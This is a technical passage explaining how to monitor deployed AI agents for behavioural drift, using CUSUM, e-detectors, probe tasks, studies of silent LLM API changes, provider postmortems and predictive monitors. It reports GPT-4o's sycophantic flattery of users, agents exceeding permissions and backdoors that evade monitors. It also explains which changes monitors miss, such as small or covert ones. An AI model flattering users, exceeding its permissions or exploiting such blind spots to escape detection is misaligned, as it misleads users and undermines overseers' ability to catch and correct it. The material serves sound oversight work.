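A team that monitors its agent will want to test for drift more than once, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. If the agent doesn't change and the team runs an independent test at the 5% level every day for 30 days, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, so a team that investigates the first significant result will probably spend time on a change that never happened.

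The shop could divide the 5% among the 30 tests and run each at about 0.17%. This keeps the total risk for the month below 5%, but each batch then needs about 4,500 tickets for the same power. The shop would also have to decide in advance how many tests it will ever run, which is awkward for an agent with no planned end date.

For continuous monitoring, statisticians instead usually control the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. At 5,000 tickets a day, a daily test at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 days, or 100,000 tickets. The question is then how quickly a monitor with that average run length can detect a real change.

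### CUSUM

The best-known answer is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It updates a score after every observation, so the shop doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill. For the refund rate, it works as follows:

1. For each ticket, divide the probability of its outcome at 7% by the probability at 5%. A refund gives 0.07 / 0.05 = 1.4, and a ticket without a refund gives 0.93 / 0.95 ≈ 0.979. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the ticket favours 7% over 5%.
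2. If the shop knew when the rate might have changed, it could multiply the ratios of all tickets since then. It doesn't know, so it considers every possible starting ticket and takes the largest product.
3. There is no need to recalculate all these products. If the largest product so far is below 1, a fresh start is better, and otherwise it is better to continue. The score *M* after ticket *n* is therefore *Mₙ* = *Lₙ* × max(*Mₙ₋₁*, 1), where *Lₙ* is the ratio for that ticket and *M₀* = 0.
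4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *c*.

| Ticket | Outcome | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no refund | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 2 | refund | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | no refund | 0.979 | 1.37 |
| 4 | refund | 1.4 | 1.92 |

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each refund adds 0.336 to the logarithm of the score, and each ticket without a refund subtracts 0.021, so one refund offsets about 16 other tickets. At a 5% refund rate, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.0034 per ticket, and the rule in step 3 keeps restarting the score. At 7%, it rises by an average of 0.0038 per ticket until it reaches ln *c*.

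### Lorden's bound

That average rise at 7% is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) between the new and old behaviour. For a refund rate that changes from *p* to *q*, the formula is

KL = *q* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.07, this is about 0.00377. In 1971, the American mathematician Gary Lorden proved that for long average run lengths, the shortest possible delay is approximately

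delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL.

Gary Lorden measured delay in the worst case, in which the change comes at the least favourable time after the least favourable earlier data. CUSUM reaches his lower bound on this delay in the limit of long average run lengths, meaning the average number of observations before a false alarm. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay at the same average run length, provided the old and new distributions are both known and the observations are independent.

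A proof in Ram and Ramdas (2026), *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, shows where the logarithm comes from. The proof divides time into blocks of *f* tickets. If the average run length is at least *γ*, then in at least one block the chance of a false alarm, given none before it, is at most *f*/*γ*. If the real change comes at the start of that block, the monitor needs a record roughly *γ* times as likely after a change as before one to raise an alarm within the block. Each ticket adds KL to the logarithm of that factor on average, so the monitor needs about ln *γ* / KL tickets.

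With an average run length of 100,000, the formula gives these delays for the shop:

| Refund rate rises from 5% to | KL per ticket | Delay in tickets | At 5,000 tickets a day | At 100 tickets a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.00099 | 11,600 | 2.3 days | 116 days |
| 7% | 0.00377 | 3,060 | 15 hours | 31 days |
| 8% | 0.00808 | 1,430 | 7 hours | 14 days |
| 10% | 0.02065 | 560 | 3 hours | 6 days |

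Halving the size of a small change roughly quadruples the delay, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 20% here. The delay also depends on how much information each observation carries. For example, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) works with signals from a language model that carry about 3.5 units of KL divergence per token, so its bound on the delay is 1.3 tokens for an average run length of 100.

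The formula is only a rough guide at realistic run lengths, because Lorden's bound is exact only in the limit. A CUSUM threshold of 100,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 100,000, but *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) warns that this choice can be very conservative. Standard approximations suggest that the refund agent's true average run length would be over 30 million tickets. A threshold of about 300 is enough for 100,000, and the average delay after a rise to 7% is then about 1,300 tickets, or six hours at 5,000 a day. But the lower threshold is safe only if the shop knows its baseline well enough to calculate that threshold.

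CUSUM still raises false alarms, as daily testing did. With an average run length of 100,000 tickets, a shop that handles 5,000 tickets a day has about a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. For the same number of false alarms, CUSUM can warn the shop within hours, whereas a daily test can't report until the end of the day.

A monitor with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm on the first ticket half the time, and otherwise waits for 200,000 tickets, has an average run length of about 100,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) therefore adds the condition that the probability of a false alarm within the first *n* observations is at most *n*/*γ*. With *γ* = 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 tickets is at most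 1%.

### Tests that are valid at every look

Newer methods let the shop check the results after every ticket without knowing exactly how its tickets vary, though the methods rely on different assumptions.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each ticket, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true refund rate. The shop can raise an alarm the first time an interval excludes 5%, and the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, by a factor of at least about 1.5 in one common construction. The method doesn't need independent tickets, but it assumes that each ticket has the same chance of a refund, given everything that came before.

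Old data delay this method's alarm. If the agent handles 100,000 tickets at a 5% refund rate before the rate rises to 7%, the average over all tickets moves very slowly, and the alarm may take more than 10,000 further tickets. The method is better suited to testing whether a new version's refund rate is above 5% than to detecting a change at an unknown time.

E-detectors solve this by starting a new test at every ticket. Each test works like a bet with a stake of $1. A ticket with a refund multiplies the money by 1.4, and a ticket without one multiplies it by 0.979. If the refund rate is 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 ≈ 1. The shop then ends with no more than $1 on average, however it decides when to stop. Statisticians call a measure of evidence with this guarantee an e-process.

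The shop places one new $1 bet per ticket, so after *n* tickets it has staked *n* dollars, and the bets are worth *n* dollars on average if nothing has changed. Shin and colleagues derive the false-alarm guarantee from this. If the alarm comes when the bets are worth $100,000 in total, the shop must have staked at least $100,000 on average by then, so the average run length before a false alarm is at least 100,000 tickets.

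Adding up the values of the bets gives the classical Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, with the update *Mₙ* = *Lₙ* × (*Mₙ₋₁* + 1). Taking the largest value instead gives CUSUM. When the shop can't calculate a tighter threshold, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum because it reaches the same threshold sooner. With a threshold of 100,000, the average delay in detecting a rise to 7% is about 1,500 tickets for the sum and about 2,800 for CUSUM.

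This guarantee holds even if tickets depend on each other or differ in their chance of a refund, as long as each one's chance, given the earlier tickets, is at most 5% before the change. The shop doesn't have to know how large the rise will be. It can run e-detectors for rises to 6%, 7% and 10% and use their average, which is itself an e-detector. At worst, the average reaches the usual threshold only when one of the three reaches three times that threshold. For a rise to 7%, this adds about 300 tickets to the delay.

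Shin and colleagues applied the method to the points difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the average before any change was at most −1. The detector looked for a rise to an average above +1 and was set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

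Conformal martingales need no stated baseline rate. The monitor scores how unusual each new ticket is, then ranks it among all the tickets so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the monitor bets that they aren't. The method assumes that tickets are exchangeable before the change, so any order of the same tickets would be equally likely. Independent tickets from an unchanging source meet this condition, but a weekly pattern violates it, so the monitor may report a quiet Sunday as a change. The monitor also has to detect a change fairly soon, because the new behaviour gradually becomes part of the data it treats as normal.

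### What a drift monitor can miss

A drift monitor may miss a change, so any claim about its completeness has to state the chance of detection, the size of the change and the number of runs. For example, somebody can check the claim that a monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% with 2,200 tickets in each batch.

The CUSUM above is designed to detect a rise in the refund rate to 7%. Its score tends to grow only if the rate is above about 5.95%. If the rate rises to 5.5%, the score still tends to fall, and the monitor raises an alarm only when chance produces enough refunds close together. With the threshold of 300, that alarm takes about 17,000 tickets on average. The monitor also can't detect a fall in the refund rate, so the shop needs a second CUSUM for that.

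A test has "power one" if it is certain to detect every change of a given kind eventually. Ramdas proves that, for independent observations, such a test exists exactly when there is a list of events, each concerning a finite number of observations, such that every change makes at least one event more likely than it could be under any permitted baseline. A rise in the refund rate above 5% meets this condition, because it makes a refund on the next ticket more likely than the baseline allows. Power one sets no deadline for the alarm, so it is a liveness guarantee with the same weakness as "the agent eventually resolves every ticket".

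Small changes can also do more total damage, because they last longer before an alarm. By Lorden's formula, a rise to 7% produces about 60 extra refunds before the alarm. A rise to 5.2% takes about 277,000 tickets to detect and produces about 550 extra refunds. A fraudster who knows the monitor can exploit this by keeping the change small. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies a problem of this kind, in which the change shrinks towards the baseline as the permitted false-alarm rate falls.

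A drift monitor can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of the recorded outcome the same, however many tickets it checks. If the agent starts to refund the wrong customers but still refunds 5% of tickets, the KL for the refund rate is zero. The shop would have to measure something else, such as the share of refunds that staff later reverse.

### How much a clean record proves

For rare violations, the shop may want to know how low the rate is rather than whether it has changed. If the true violation rate is *p*, the probability that the agent completes *n* runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* runs without a violation, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

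The shop needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 contains a violation. Collecting them takes six days at 5,000 tickets a day and 300 days at 100 a day. If one violation occurs, the shop needs about 47,000 runs in total to show the same thing.

The rule assumes that runs are independent, that they resemble the runs the shop cares about, and that the monitor catches every violation. If the monitor catches only half of them, 30,000 runs without an alarm support a bound of 2 in 10,000. The shop also has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it restarts the count after every violation and stops at the first clean stretch of 30,000, it will eventually get one even if the true rate is above 1 in 10,000.

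Detecting a change in such a rare event takes even longer. With an average run length of 100,000 tickets between false alarms, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 300,000 tickets for a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Where the shop can write a rule that checks every action for a serious violation, it should use one.

### When the tickets change

Even a correct alarm about the refund rate doesn't show that the agent has changed. Suppose the shop sells a faulty batch of kettles, and more customers write about damaged goods:

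| Type of ticket | Share before | Share after | Refund rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 10% | 16.7% | 32% |
| Everything else | 90% | 83.3% | 2% |

The overall refund rate rises from 5% to 7%, although the agent treats each type of ticket as before. Conversely, if damaged-goods tickets become rarer while the agent becomes more likely to refund each type of ticket, the overall rate may stay at 5% and the monitor will miss the change in the agent.

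The shop can reduce this problem by comparing each ticket with the baseline for its type. Suppose it looks for a 40% rise in both refund rates. A refund still multiplies the score by 1.4. A ticket without a refund now multiplies it by 0.81 if it is for damaged goods and by 0.99 otherwise, because such a rise would make tickets without refunds noticeably rarer only among those for damaged goods. An increase in damaged kettles alone then no longer pushes the score up. The types have to come from a source other than the agent, because a change in the agent's labelling could hide a change in its refunds or look like one. The correction also works only for differences the shop records. For example, it can't account for customers becoming more persistent if the types of ticket stay the same.

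A more direct check is to give the agent the same test tickets every day, in a copy of the shop's systems where no real money moves. A lasting change in the results of these probe tasks must then come from the agent or from something it depends on, such as its model, instructions or tools.

Probes can also detect drift much faster than live monitoring. If the agent used to refund a particular test ticket in 2% of runs and now refunds it in 50%, the KL divergence is about 1.27 per run. Lorden's formula then gives a detection delay of about nine runs.

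Probes cover only the situations that somebody included, so running 100 probes 22 times gives 2,200 results about the same 100 tickets, not about the shop's customers in general. The shop therefore needs both the probe results and the live refund rate. If the live rate rises and the probe results stay the same, the tickets have probably changed, or the agent has changed in a way no probe covers. If only the probe results change, the agent has probably changed, but the affected cases may be too rare among real customers to move the live rate yet.

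### Late outcomes

A shop records a refund within seconds but may not learn for weeks that it was a mistake. If the bank reports disputed payments after 30 days, a drift monitor for disputes is delayed by those 30 days plus the time it takes to collect the tickets that Lorden's formula requires. At 5,000 tickets a day, the bank's 30 days could account for nearly all of the delay.

Late outcomes can also make recent tickets look better than they are. Suppose 40% of complaints arrive within a week. Last week's tickets will seem to cause less than half as many complaints as those from a year ago, because most of their complaints haven't arrived yet. The shop should compare tickets at the same age, for example by counting only complaints from the first seven days. This comparison is fair, but it misses problems that customers discover after that.

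### Many metrics at once

The shop will probably also want to monitor message length, handovers, tool errors and other figures. If it has 20 independent monitors, each with an average run length of 100,000 tickets, together they will raise a false alarm about every 5,000 tickets, or once a day.

The shop can correct this by making each monitor 20 times stricter, with an average run length of 2 million. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, so for a refund rate of 7% it rises from about 3,060 to 3,850 tickets. Averaging 20 e-detectors and keeping the threshold at 100,000 adds a similar delay, and its guarantee holds even if the metrics depend on each other, as they usually do. For instance, an agent that writes longer messages may also take longer and cost more.

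These corrections work only if the shop includes every metric it looks at. If somebody searches 200 charts after a complaint and finds one that has moved, the shop should treat the result as a hypothesis to test on new tickets.

### Baselines that move

The calculations so far assume that the refund rate before any change is known to be 5%. If the shop estimates it from 2,200 tickets, the standard error is almost half a percentage point, so the true rate could easily be 5.5%. The CUSUM with a threshold of 300 would then raise a false alarm about every 17,000 tickets instead of every 100,000.

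The true rate may also change for harmless reasons, such as returns after Christmas. The shop could allow for this by accepting any baseline up to 6%. Ram and Ramdas show that Lorden's formula still applies to such a range if KL is taken as the smallest divergence between the new behaviour and any permitted baseline. To detect a rise to 7%, the shop must then distinguish 7% from 6%, and the delay grows from about 3,060 tickets to about 13,600.

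Another option is to compare each week with the week before. This adapts to the seasons but can miss a slow change completely. Suppose the refund rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 5% to 7% over 20 weeks. With 35,000 tickets a week, the difference between consecutive weeks is only about 0.6 standard errors at first, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has only about a 9% chance of detecting it. A fixed reference from before the rise would show the change clearly within a few weeks. The shop can use both, and replace the fixed reference only after somebody has checked that the new behaviour is acceptable.

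## What have drift tests found in deployed language models?

Many companies rent their agent's language model from a provider, which can change the model, or the software and hardware that run it, without telling them. Researchers have built tests for such changes. Most send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the replies, as the shop's probe tasks do.

### Tests on deliberate changes

In a controlled test, researchers change a model themselves, so they know which alarms are correct. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used a form of the betting method described earlier to detect changes in one behaviour, such as toxic language:

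1. The test sends the same prompt to the original model and the current one.
2. A scoring program gives each reply a score from 0 to 1.
3. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on a difference between the two models. The test starts with $1 and raises an alarm at $20.

If the behaviour hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the operator looks. Richter and colleagues trained three open-weight models to lose their safety behaviour and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least-changed versions almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

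The operator can also set a tolerance so that small differences don't count as a change. To try this, Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test detected the change in all five versions every time.

The method needs a program to score the behaviour. It also isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that alters the model's replies only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

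Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text of replies directly, so their test needs no scoring program. It counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If replies from the same source match more often than replies from different sources, the sources probably differ. They tried the test on models changed by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, or watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts and a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against these changes. It had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

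A probe can sometimes detect drift without targeting the behaviour that changed. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles also changed. The test detected this more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

### Tests that need only one token

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some providers return the highest of these. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test that uses these probabilities. It sends the single letter "x" and records the logarithms of the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply. These values vary even between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests before comparing two periods.

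In an evaluation on 290 altered versions of five models, some changed by only one training step, the probability-based test distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.915. A test based on algebra questions reached 0.878, and the method of Gao and colleagues reached 0.670. The confidence intervals for the two best tests overlap. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the probability-based test and $332 with the algebra questions.

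In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities. (An endpoint is an address through which a provider offers one model.) They therefore developed B3IT, a test that needs only the model's reply. B3IT sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always choose the most probable token. It then looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place and the reply varies between them. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and one of the two tokens then disappears from the replies.

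With five such prompts and three replies to each, B3IT had an AUROC of about 0.9 on a similar set of altered models. Its AUROC was 0.87 even when the alteration was a single training step.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a monitor takes to detect a change. The system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests per check and accumulates evidence of change from a baseline in a way that accounts for repeated testing. The researchers ran it every hour and made five kinds of change to a model without adjusting the monitor. It reported a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and quantisation at the next check. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect. This fits the theory that small changes take much longer to detect, but five kinds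 of change are too few to estimate how often the monitor would miss one. Some of the researchers work for the organisation that runs the monitoring service.

### Changes in live services

Researchers have also used these tests on commercial endpoints, where they usually can't find out what the provider did.

| Test | Endpoints | Period | Findings | Confirmed by a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 31 | summer 2024 | 11 differed from the published model | no confirmation reported |
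| Log-probability tracking | 189 | over 4 months in 2025 | 37 suspected changes | none |
| B3IT | 53 | 23 days | 8 suspected changes | 1, by a public changelog |

Gao and colleagues compared each endpoint with the model weights that Meta had published, so the 11 endpoints in the top row may not have changed over time. The tests used a 1% significance level, so chance alone should account for fewer than one of the 11. Some replies differed from the published model's as much as a different model's would. But a difference doesn't always mean worse results. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. One of the researchers also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

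To track log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's replies with the previous day's. They reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. These conditions should make false alarms rare, but they don't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, and the method can miss a slow change. The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

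In B3IT's confirmed case, Together AI replaced the model completely. Its changelog shows that on January 29 it began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the replies stayed different for at least four days, so an operator using the same rule would have to wait that long for an alarm.

Stability Monitor also found one change that a provider confirmed. In December 2025, it raised an alarm about a model served by Parasail, which said it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November had produced an alarm. Leshin and colleagues note that providers may spread requests over different kinds of machine, so replies can vary all the time. For the alarms to be useful, a customer of such a provider would need a baseline that includes this variation.

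### Drift in agents and their tools

An agent can also change because one of its tools has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) measured this for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. It repeated recorded tool calls over at least 77 days. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools differed from their first recordings, although all 16 servers still reported their original version numbers. One of the seven reported current conditions, so its changes were not a fault. Three other tools appeared to drift only because of the test software or the computer that ran it.

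This evidence comes from real services, but it concerns the tools, not what agents did with them. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index for the agents themselves that combines 12 measures, including how often an agent uses each tool, the order of its tool calls and the values it sends. A shop could calculate these from its recorded runs. But the three tool measures make up only a quarter of the index, so an agent that began to pay larger refunds might barely change the total. The shop would do better to monitor refund amounts separately.

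"Drift" can also mean that an agent exceeds its permissions during a single run, as it does in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 648 tasks. The benchmark includes a task only if at least two of eight trial runs showed such drift, so its results can't show how common the problem is in deployment.

### Seven changes that providers were slow to correct

Anthropic and OpenAI have published three accounts of changes that made their products worse and took days or weeks to correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update that made GPT-4o flatter and agree with users too much. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three changes to its coding agent.

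| Change | Began | Share affected | First fix or reversal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 | 30 days |
| Claude: corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | not published | September 2 | 8 days |
| Claude: faulty token selection | August 25 or 26, 2025 | not published | September 4 | 9 or 10 days |
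| GPT-4o: sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | rollout complete on April 25 | April 27 | 3 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | not published | April 7 | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | sessions that had been idle for over an hour | April 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code: limits on reply length | April 16, 2026 | not published | April 20 | 4 days |

The delays are measured up to the first fix because the accounts rarely give a date of diagnosis. On September 12, 38 days after the routing fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, reported that the company had identified all the causes of the 2025 faults.

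User complaints were the main signal in both of Anthropic's accounts, and user feedback was one of several signals at OpenAI. These cases show what caused the delay when monitoring failed, but they can't show how often it fails, because a company is unlikely to publish an account of a fault that its monitors caught within an hour.

### When most requests are healthy

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. At first, more than 99% of requests to Sonnet 4 were still routed correctly, so any average over all requests hardly changed.

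Suppose a monitor scores every reply, and 5% of normal replies fail compared with 15% of misrouted ones. Anthropic published no such rates, so these are only for illustration. With an average run length of 100,000 requests, Lorden's formula gives these delays:

| Requests monitored | Failure rate after the fault | Delay in requests |
|---|---|---|
| All, with 0.8% misrouted | 5.08% | 1,700,000 |
| All, with 16% misrouted | 6.6% | 4,700 |
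| Misrouted requests only | 15% | 160 |

Between the top two rows, the share of misrouted requests rises by a factor of 20 and the delay falls by a factor of more than 350. Grouping requests by type of server would also shorten the delay, but the monitor would have to record which server handled each request. At a share of 0.8%, the 160 misrouted requests would arrive among about 20,000 requests, so the alarm would come after that many instead of 1.7 million.

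A service with millions of users could collect even 1.7 million scored replies fairly quickly. But Anthropic relied mainly on benchmarks, along with spot checks and trial releases to small groups. If a benchmark sends 1,000 prompts and 0.8% are misrouted, only eight reach the wrong servers, which adds about one failure at the failure rates above. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier evaluations didn't cover the faulty routing well.

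Overall averages also understated how badly some users were affected. After one misrouted request, a user's later requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one misrouted message. A monitor that grouped replies by user or session could have found these clusters of failures.

On August 29, a change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the fault much more common, and complaints rose sharply. Staff didn't immediately connect the complaints to the change, because it was routine and other faults with different symptoms were also active. A drift alarm that day would have confirmed that quality had fallen, but staff would still have had to find the cause.

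Chauvin and colleagues mention these faults as a reason to monitor endpoints, but B3IT would probably have missed the routing fault. It sends 15 requests per check, so with 0.8% of requests misrouted, about 89% of checks would not have reached a wrong server.

### When the measurement is wrong

OpenAI had plenty of data, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Before the release, OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Its other evaluations generally looked good too.

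People may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up, so the A/B test results could improve as the model became more sycophantic. A larger test would probably have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and believes this may have contributed to the sycophancy.

Some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive. After the update had reached everyone, the company decided from two days of usage data and feedback that something was wrong.

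A different measurement could also have helped with Anthropic's corrupted output, a fault that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. Benchmarks didn't capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rule that flags unexpected characters could have raised an alarm on the first reply it checked that contained them, without estimating a rate. It would need exceptions for translations and would miss corruption that produced ordinary English words. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

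The fault in token selection was harder to measure. It sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so a test that ran each prompt once could easily have missed the fault. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result.

### When the model hasn't changed

The three changes to Claude Code in 2026 affected the software around the model, and Anthropic confirmed that its API was unaffected. A test of the model through the API would therefore have missed the changes, however many requests it made. To detect such changes, the shop's probe tasks have to run through the whole agent, with its real instructions, tools and stored conversation.

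Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning for use in later steps. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. A drift test that starts a new session and finishes in ten minutes can't trigger this bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

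Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction that told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 words in a final reply. The tests found no decline, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. Drops of this size are hard to detect. For example, detecting a fall in pass rate from 70% to 67% with 80% power takes about 3,800 independent runs of each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. The earlier tests may have missed the drop because they were too small or covered the wrong tasks, but Anthropic didn't publish the size of its evaluations, so the reason is unclear.

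The longest delay in the table mostly reflects a deliberate decision, not a failure of detection. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, told users, and knew from its own tests that quality would fall slightly. It reversed the decision after users objected. If the company had set the tolerance for a drift monitor, the loss would have fallen within it.

### Long agent runs

The endpoint tests examine single replies, and some examine only the first token. None repeats a task with dozens of tool calls to check whether the agent still finishes it correctly.

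A small change in single replies could matter much more over a long run. If the chance of a serious error at each step rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one in 50 steps rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them, but agents sometimes recover from errors, and one error can also lead to others. Tests on single replies therefore can't show whether a change will affect completed tasks, or by how much.

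Testing whole runs takes many model calls. By the same calculation as for refunds, the shop would need two batches of about 2,200 runs to detect a rise in failures from 5% to 7%. At 50 model calls per run, each batch takes 110,000 calls. The shop can't treat these as 110,000 independent observations, because each step in a run depends on the steps before it.

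## Can a model of past runs give warning during a single run?

A predictive monitor learns how runs develop from the same records of past runs that a drift monitor uses. For example, it can learn how often a ticket ends in a violation after the customer has asked for the same refund twice. During a new run, it estimates the chance of a violation and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches a threshold.

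A shop that can block payments can enforce its refund limit without a forecast, but a warning gives it time to ask a supervisor before the agent requests the money. Forecasts are more useful when the monitor can't block the harmful action, for example because it receives the record of a refund only after the payment.

### A small chain for the refund agent

Many predictive monitors use a Markov chain and assume that the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the shop uses five states:

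- Repeated request: the customer has just asked again for a refund that the agent didn't give.
- Near limit: refunds on the ticket total more than $150 but at most $200, with no approval.
- Violation: the total has passed $200 with no approval.
- Closed: the ticket has ended without a violation.
- Normal: everything else.

From its past runs, the shop counts how often each state followed each other state after one agent action. The figures in the table are invented. The table's last column gives the chance that the ticket ends in a violation.

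| Current state | Next: normal | Next: repeated request | Next: near limit | Next: closed | Next: violation | Chance of ending in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 2% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Repeated request | 50% | 30% | 13% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| Near limit | 0% | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

To calculate the last column, write *N*, *R* and *L* for the chance of a violation from "normal", "repeated request" and "near limit". A ticket near the limit has a 10% chance of a violation at the next action and a 50% chance of staying where it is, so *L* = 0.1 + 0.5*L*, which gives *L* = 0.2. The other two chances satisfy

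- *N* = 0.8*N* + 0.02*R*
- *R* = 0.5*N* + 0.3*R* + 0.13 × 0.2

The equation for *N* makes *N* a tenth of *R*. Substituting this into the equation for *R* gives *R* = 0.04 and *N* = 0.004.

With 5,000 tickets a day, all starting in "normal", the shop can expect 20 violations. Its choice of threshold decides when the alarms come:

| Alarm when the chance reaches | State that triggers it | Alarms a day | Violations among them | Average warning |
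|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | repeated request | 500 | 20 | 4 actions |
| 10% | near limit | 100 | 20 | 2 actions |
| 30% | none before the violation | 0 | 0 | none |

The 3% threshold gives warning two actions earlier than the 10% threshold but raises 400 more false alarms a day. Even at 10%, four in five alarms are false, although the chain in this example is exactly right. Most tickets near the limit close without a violation, and only more information about each ticket could distinguish them from those that end in one.

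Such a monitor can't be sound in the sense used for per-action monitors, because its alarms mark a risk rather than a violation. The shop can instead check whether the forecasts are calibrated, which here means that about 20% of near-limit tickets end in a violation. But if staff intervene at every alarm, the shop no longer learns how those tickets would have ended without intervention.

The chain also treats a customer's second and sixth requests alike. The shop could give them separate states, but it would then need enough past runs to estimate the figures for each.

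### ProbGuard

ProbGuard builds chains like this for AI agents. A developer supplies a safety rule and code that reports which of the rule's conditions are true at each step. Each combination of true and false conditions is one state. For the rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long with the stove on, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

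ProbGuard counts the moves between states in recorded runs. In its standard form, it adds one to the count of every move that makes sense, so a move missing from the records still gets a small probability. It then calculates the chance of staying safe from each state and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

The rule may include a deadline. For example, a car must start moving within 10 seconds of a green light if the road ahead is clear. Unlike an ordinary progress monitor, ProbGuard can estimate the chance of a missed deadline while there is still time to act, because it adds a countdown to the state.

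ProbGuard's developers tested it on Apollo, self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. In all seven scenarios that led to a violation, the warning came first. They also measured false alarms on safe drives:

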